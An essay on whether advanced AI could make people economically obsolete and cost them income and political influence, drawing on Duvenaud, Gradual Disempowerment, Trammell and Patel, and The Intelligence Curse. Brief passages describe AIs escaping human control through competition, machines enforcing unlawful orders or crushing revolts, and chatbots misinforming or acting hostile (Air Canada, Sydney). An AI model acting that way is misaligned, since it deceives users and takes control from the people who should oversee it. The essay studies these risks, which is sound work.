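Liability law usually determines who must pay for a mistake, regardless of whether a person made it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling gives companies a reason to check their machines' output, but a company whose machine rarely errs can simply pay for the errors. Keep the Future Human proposes a stricter rule for AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous. Developing or operating such AI would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, so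 developers and operators would be liable for harm even if they had been careful.

Liability could also discourage employers from using human workers. If machines become clearly safer than surgeons, a hospital that lets a surgeon operate may have to defend that choice in court. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people will come to see it as irresponsible to involve humans in important decisions. He compared human workers to 12-year-olds, who are illegal to hire and whom most employers wouldn't want even for a dollar an hour.

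Laws that preserve jobs can last a long time. Oregon banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1951 and did not fully lift the ban statewide until 2023, and New Jersey kept a similar law, even though drivers could do the work themselves. But the ban cost each driver little, while a law that kept people in every job would make society give up most of what machines could add. This loss would grow as machines improved.

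### Choosing which machines to build

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that societies can change the direction of technology as well as its speed. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that people with power choose which machines to develop. A hospital, for example, could pay for software that replaces nurses or for software that lets nurses make more of the decisions now reserved for doctors. Both are innovations, but the first reduces demand for nurses and the second increases it.

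Taxes may lead firms to automate more than is efficient. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at roughly 25 to 34 per cent, but equipment and software at about 5 per cent after a 2017 reform. Suppose taxes add 30 per cent to the cost of a worker and 5 per cent to the cost of a machine. If a worker costs $100 before tax, the employer pays $130, and would save money by using any machine that costs less than about $124 before tax. A worker could therefore lose a job to a machine that costs society up to about $24 more.

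Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, doubts that anyone can sort technologies into those that replace workers and those that help them. In *Do we want less automation?* (2023), he, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb argued that automating one person's skill can create opportunities for others. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the streets. Navigation software made that knowledge much less valuable, and let many people without it drive for a living. A policy against software that replaces skilled workers would have kept those people out of the job.

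Gans's argument is a serious problem for anyone who would have to decide which projects to subsidise. It doesn't answer the complaint about taxes, because a government could change those without picking any technologies. It also depends on machines doing only part of the work. The new drivers gained because the software couldn't drive. If a machine can both navigate and drive, neither the old drivers nor the new ones benefit, so Gans gives no reason to expect human work to survive once machines can do all the work.

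Acemoglu's argument that people can choose how AI develops gives a reason to think machines won't be used wherever they could be, but only if people start influencing its development early and keep doing so. Once a firm somewhere has built a machine that can replace nurses, a country that didn't want it built has to keep it out. The AI Now Institute urges people to contest the direction of AI instead of treating it as inevitable. But the owners of machines may be the ones who decide that direction, since they have money and a strong interest in the outcome.

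### Obsolescence through disuse

People can become practically obsolete without machines improving at all if they lose the ability to do the work themselves.

Doctors at four Polish centres may have become worse at finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, within months of starting to use AI. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during colonoscopies, but they continued to do some examinations without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared the unaided examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

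The likely explanation is that doctors who get used to a machine pointing things out search less carefully without it. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas or busier doctors. The study was also too short to show whether the skill would keep declining or how quickly it would come back.

A decline like this could make people obsolete even if machines don't improve. Suppose a machine alone finds adenomas in 25 patients out of 100, a doctor alone in 28, and the two together in 32. Removing the doctor would mean missing seven more cases. After years of relying on the machine, the doctor finds only 22 alone and accepts whatever the machine marks, so together they find 25. She is now obsolete at spotting adenomas, because removing her would not change how many cases are found. Patients are worse off, with seven fewer cases found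 than before.

The next generation may never acquire the skill. Narayanan describes a "dependence spiral", in which he is tempted to use AI for the tasks he hasn't mastered, and then loses what little ability he had. Similarly, firms that stop hiring beginners because AI does their work can find in twenty years that they have no experienced staff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that the mere expectation of capable AI could discourage people from training, which would make society rely on AI sooner.

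Societies could prevent much of this. A hospital could have its doctors do every fifth examination unaided for practice. If doctors find adenomas in 32 of every 100 patients with a machine and in 28 without one, they would miss adenomas in nearly one more patient per hundred under this policy, and the hospital would have to explain this to its patients.

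## Does losing economic value mean losing income and influence?

The dependence premise is that people's income, rights and influence depend on their work being needed. Even if all the premises about work are true and a bookkeeper can no longer earn enough to eat, she may still have food and a say in how her country is run if the dependence premise is false. Retired people with pensions, shares and a vote are already exceptions to it. The dispute is about whether almost everybody could live as they do.

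### Living without wages

People who earn nothing from work can live on what they own, on payments from the state, or on charity. But Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Even if machines multiplied quickly, these people would have no net wealth on which to earn a return.

What people own also matters. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Company shares should do better than houses, but 42 per cent of Americans held none in 2022.

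Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. Because shares will probably gain more than houses, Trammell and Patel suggest a figure of about 0.95. The highest income Gini ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

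Drawing on the economist Thomas Piketty, they expect the gap to keep growing after that because rich people save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. In the past, this tended to correct itself because extra machines needed workers to run them, which pushed wages up and returns down. That correction would disappear if machines needed no workers.

Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 20 per cent a year on it. One saves nine-tenths of its income and the other saves half. After 50 years the first family is 33 times as rich as the second, but the second is 117 times as rich as it was at the start. Extreme inequality therefore doesn't have to mean poverty. The gap harms the poorer family only if the richer one outbids it for something scarce, such as land, or uses its money to change the rules.

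The state could support people who own nothing, and growth would make this cheap. If output grows a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it equals what the whole economy used to produce. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, since high incomes would no longer be a reward for hard work.

Taxes on capital are hard to collect because investors can move their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. She puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after about a decade, and if it earns 100 per cent, after less than a year. They therefore want a progressive tax on capital worldwide, but they admit that it would slow growth and that countries would find it hard to agree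 on. A country that refused to join might attract so much capital that its economy outgrew all the others combined.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that these arguments skip the long period in which people still earn wages. Investors buy machines only if the return covers the machines' loss of value and leaves perhaps 3 to 5 per cent to compensate them for waiting. Suppose a $100 robot earns $30 a year but loses $26 of its value because next year's model is better, so its owner makes 4 per cent. If progress speeds up and the robot loses $30, she makes nothing and stops buying robots. Capital might therefore stop accumulating while workers still receive a fifth or a third of all income. As long as workers use machines, a tax on capital also leaves them with fewer machines and lower wages.

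This is a good reason not to tax capital heavily too early. But it hardly applies to the bookkeeper, because a tax can't lower wages she no longer earns, though slower growth would leave less money to support her. Albrecht's doubt that wages will ever matter so little is a doubt about the earlier premises.

The problem is worse for people in poor countries. Those countries have been catching up with rich ones by importing equipment for underused workers, which won't help if machines can run without workers. Selling natural resources wouldn't replace the lost income, since resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income. Voters in Bangladesh also can't tax profits made in California.

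Finally, people can live off their property only if others respect their ownership. In David Duvenaud's 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin suggested that people will get richer and more powerful than ever if they own all the AIs. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections before the industrial revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Similarly, kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

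The aristocrats missed out on the gains from industry because they owned farmland rather than factories. Someone with a share in every company would avoid that problem, but small investors can't easily get one. Trammell and Patel report that private firms, which are mostly closed to the public, held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. Losing influence also needn't mean losing income, since the British monarch has very little power and a great deal of money. Duvenaud himself says he has no "slam-dunk story" in which people fail to keep even a small share, but he worries that they would be very vulnerable because they would neither produce anything nor make the decisions.

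### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Duvenaud wrote with Jan Kulveit and others, argues that people could lose control of society even if every AI did as its operator told it. The economy, culture and the state mostly serve people reasonably well today. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because none of these systems can work unless people take part. Kulveit and his colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen what happens without it.

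Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Household spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output in the United States. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which households buy 70, and that output then grows to 10,000 units while households, now living on dividends and state payments, buy 300. Households can buy more than four times as much as before, but their share of demand has fallen from 70 to 3 per cent. The rest comes from elsewhere, such as companies building data centres for one another.

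In what the paper calls *relative disempowerment*, people are well off but control very little of what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because the machine economy has outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has so far depended on people to pass it on. Harmful ideologies have often spread, but one that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. If AIs write, recommend and read most cultural content, an ideology could survive even if it ruined all its human followers.

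The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, and people rather than machines made Sydney famous, so the example shows only that machines can help keep an idea going.

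A state depends on people for money, force and administration. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to educate its workers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives, and officials can delay carrying out orders. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, and machines do the policing and paperwork, the government loses these reasons to treat its citizens well, even if it still holds elections.

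Companies can use their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. This could keep voters from using the state to correct the economy, or public opinion from correcting the state. A remedy for one system can also weaken another. If the state replaces lost wages with a monthly payment, people have an income again, but the government gains power over them because it can threaten to stop paying. Competition alone could cause people to lose income and influence, without anyone planning it.

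Each step is plausible, but the paper offers little evidence of how strong any of them is. The step about the state matters most, because a government that stayed loyal to its voters could tax the machines, share out the proceeds and limit what AI companies do, which would make the other problems much easier to manage.

### Do states look after people because they need them?

Duvenaud told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them, and that countries that educated their people and gave them political power ended up with better armies and more productive economies.

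People can be treated very badly even when their labor is needed. Plantation owners needed slaves, and feudal lords needed peasants. Workers in the industrial era seem to have fared better because they did work that goes better when workers are educated and free, and because they could refuse to do it.

It is harder to tell whether people can be safe without being needed, because no country has ever had a population that was mostly unneeded. Pensioners live well in many rich democracies without working, but they are a minority, and most of the workers who support them expect to retire too.

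Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, shares the paper's fears but doubts that people are represented because they pay taxes. He mentions Mitt Romney's remark about the 47 per cent of Americans who paid no federal income tax but could still vote. He thinks people's influence comes from what they can do if the government ignores them, such as striking, rebelling or not turning up for work.

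Duvenaud expects people without jobs to cause more trouble than governments will tolerate. Today most protesters have to go to work in the morning. He thinks that if 30 or 40 per cent of the population could block roads all day, the state would have to restrict their freedom or collapse. Wiblin saw a tension in the idea that people would lose political power because they had become such effective activists, and Duvenaud agreed that this was his view.

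He adds that people living on a fixed pot of state money would have less reason to want freedom for one another, because anyone who argues successfully for a bigger payment takes it from somebody else. (He concedes that this fails if they can persuade the government to enlarge the pot.)

There is another way to deal with protesters, which is to pay them. Some oil states have done exactly that.

### Oil money and democracy

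Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a state that gets its revenue from AI with one that gets it from oil. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. AI removes the first reason. For example, parents may always prefer human teachers, but a state that earns nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to pay for schools.

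Many countries rich in oil or minerals are poor and badly governed, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine's examples show how much the outcome varies. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received just over $8,000 per person from natural resources, and the same autocrats had ruled them since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the money.

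For this comparison, Drago and Laine draw on a study by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. On that account, Omanis did well because their rulers had reason to fear them, even though the oil money didn't depend on their work.

Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the famous case, had been a stable democracy since 1905 when it found oil, with an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. Such countries tend to have good courts and officials as well as elections, so it is hard to say which of these protected them.

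The source of a government's money can't alone explain how well its people live. Drago and Laine suggest that we will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when state budgets look like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By their figures, Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Congo gets about a third from mining. But in Congo, 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

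Norway isn't a full test either, because it still needs its people. Norwegians staff the hospitals and the army, and most of the government's revenue comes from something other than oil. A state run by machines might need nobody, which is one reason Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Another is that oil, unlike AI, runs out, so even Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them. Machines could also detect a revolt early and put it down with drones, and then rulers wouldn't need to buy people off as Oman's did. Even rulers who had already done so could stop paying once the danger had passed.

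The outlook for people seems better with AI than with oil in some ways. The United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, has long had elections and independent courts, so it starts out more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. Supporting people could also take a far smaller share of income than it does in an oil state. But a low cost alone wouldn't protect them, since Equatorial Guinea's rulers could easily have afforded to save more children and didn't.

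Drago and Laine argue that even a well-meaning state might have to cut support for its people, because rivals that spent nothing on theirs would outgrow it. The size of this disadvantage depends on how much the state spends. Suppose a country that reinvests everything grows by 30 per cent a year, and that growth falls in proportion to the share of output it spends on people instead. If it spends 1 per cent, after 50 years its economy is 11 per cent smaller than that of a rival that spends nothing. If it spends 20 per cent, its economy is less than a tenth of the rival's size. Competition is therefore most dangerous early on, when many people have lost their wages but the economy hasn't yet grown enough to support them with a small share of output.

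### Keeping power without working

One objection is that votes and legal rights don't depend on having a job. Unemployed people can still sue, and their votes count as much as anyone else's.

Kulveit and his colleagues could accept that and still worry about who carries out the judge's orders. People do this now, and they can refuse an illegal command. If machines replace them, the outcome depends on whose instructions the machines follow. A machine police force that obeyed only lawful orders might protect people's rights better than human officers do, while one that obeyed the president personally would make the courts powerless. So the objection holds only if somebody makes sure that the machines obey only lawful orders.

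Trammell and Patel think democracy can survive after labour has lost its value. They suggest that real power may come from being "necessary for production" or "sufficient for destruction", and that many people could have the second kind even if nobody needs their work. They compare this to exercise. People used to keep fit through physical work, and when that work disappeared, the solution was to go to the gym.

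Sharing out the power to destroy is much more dangerous than sharing out the power to withhold work, because workers can end a strike once they get what they want, but a released virus can't be recalled. Trammell and Patel want people to have enough destructive power to demand a say but not enough to devastate the world, and they don't explain how to arrange that. A government with machine soldiers would also try to take this power away.

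A different objection is that people will own the AIs and therefore control them. Zvi understands this to be the economist Tyler Cowen's view, and replies that competition will lead many owners to let their AIs act on their own.

Even if Cowen is right, most people might not benefit. If ten families on an island owned all the machines, and the machines obeyed them perfectly, the other thousand inhabitants would have no more say than if the machines had taken over. Obedient machines would keep humanity as a whole from losing control, but nearly everyone could still lose it to a few owners.

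The most practical reply is to secure institutions in advance, while people are still needed and have some bargaining power. Drago and Laine want to spread control of AI among ordinary users, strengthen democracy, and build technology that keeps people useful for as long as possible. Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep human work essential forever, so they would rather spread the ownership of capital. Widespread ownership is harder to take away than monthly payments, because a government can just stop sending payments but would have to seize shares from millions of people.

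*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of important decisions, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests. It expects limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more they cost firms, the more firms gain by getting around them. It says nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process altogether. Zvi is more pessimistic, and asks what use human oversight is if the overseers don't understand the decisions and know they will be replaced if they slow things down.

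These replies show that advance protection could fail, but not that it must. Norway's institutions have resisted the temptations of oil for decades. We can't tell from history whether such institutions could hold for centuries if nobody needed the people they protect.

### Being needed and having worth

Saying that nobody needs a person doesn't imply that the person is worthless, though some people hear "obsolete" that way. A newborn baby and a man with advanced dementia produce nothing, but almost everybody thinks it matters what happens to them. To get from "not needed" to "without value", the argument needs another premise, which few people defend, that a person's worth consists in what they contribute.

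Writers who predict obsolescence mostly assume that people would still matter if they lost their economic value. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, which would make little sense if people mattered only while they were useful. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises a Guardian article in which Duvenaud warns that businesses may find it hard to justify hiring people. He also recommends strengthening people's ability to organise and speak up for themselves, which suggests he thinks they would still matter.

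Price is a poor guide to value, even for goods and services. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a digital product can cost almost nothing and still do immense good. Ruan proposes judging things by how much they help people and communities flourish. On that view, work is valuable because of what it does for people, so it makes no sense to value people only for their work.

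Ruan also distinguishes losing paid tasks from losing a valued role. The second loss resembles one Restrepo describes, in which people keep their income but no longer feel that their work helps anyone. A village doctor replaced by a machine may have a worse life because she has lost that role, but she matters as much as she did before.

A more serious moral argument is that other beings might make better use of the resources people live on. Duvenaud imagines a future government that calls a family living on an acre of land criminally decadent, because the same land and energy could run millions of virtual minds that it finds more deserving. He predicts this attitude but doesn't endorse it. The argument would need to show that such minds have experiences that matter, and that this would justify taking the land. It depends on how much different lives are worth, and hardly at all on whether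 anybody needs the family's work.

Duvenaud thinks people should stay in control and decide such questions for themselves. He says it would be very surprising if the best possible world required everyone alive now to die or have a terrible time. Wiblin points out that if some things are good regardless of what anyone thinks, machines could in principle bring about a good future that no human had approved. That possibility is no reason to expect that machines that took over through competition would do so.

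Beliefs about people's worth can still affect whether they receive an income. Duvenaud expects that if everybody lives on state payments, governments will have to decide whose way of life deserves support. Voters who think that only people who contribute deserve an income may refuse to pay for those who can't find work. If enough voters refuse, people who lose their jobs will also lose their income, however rich the country is.
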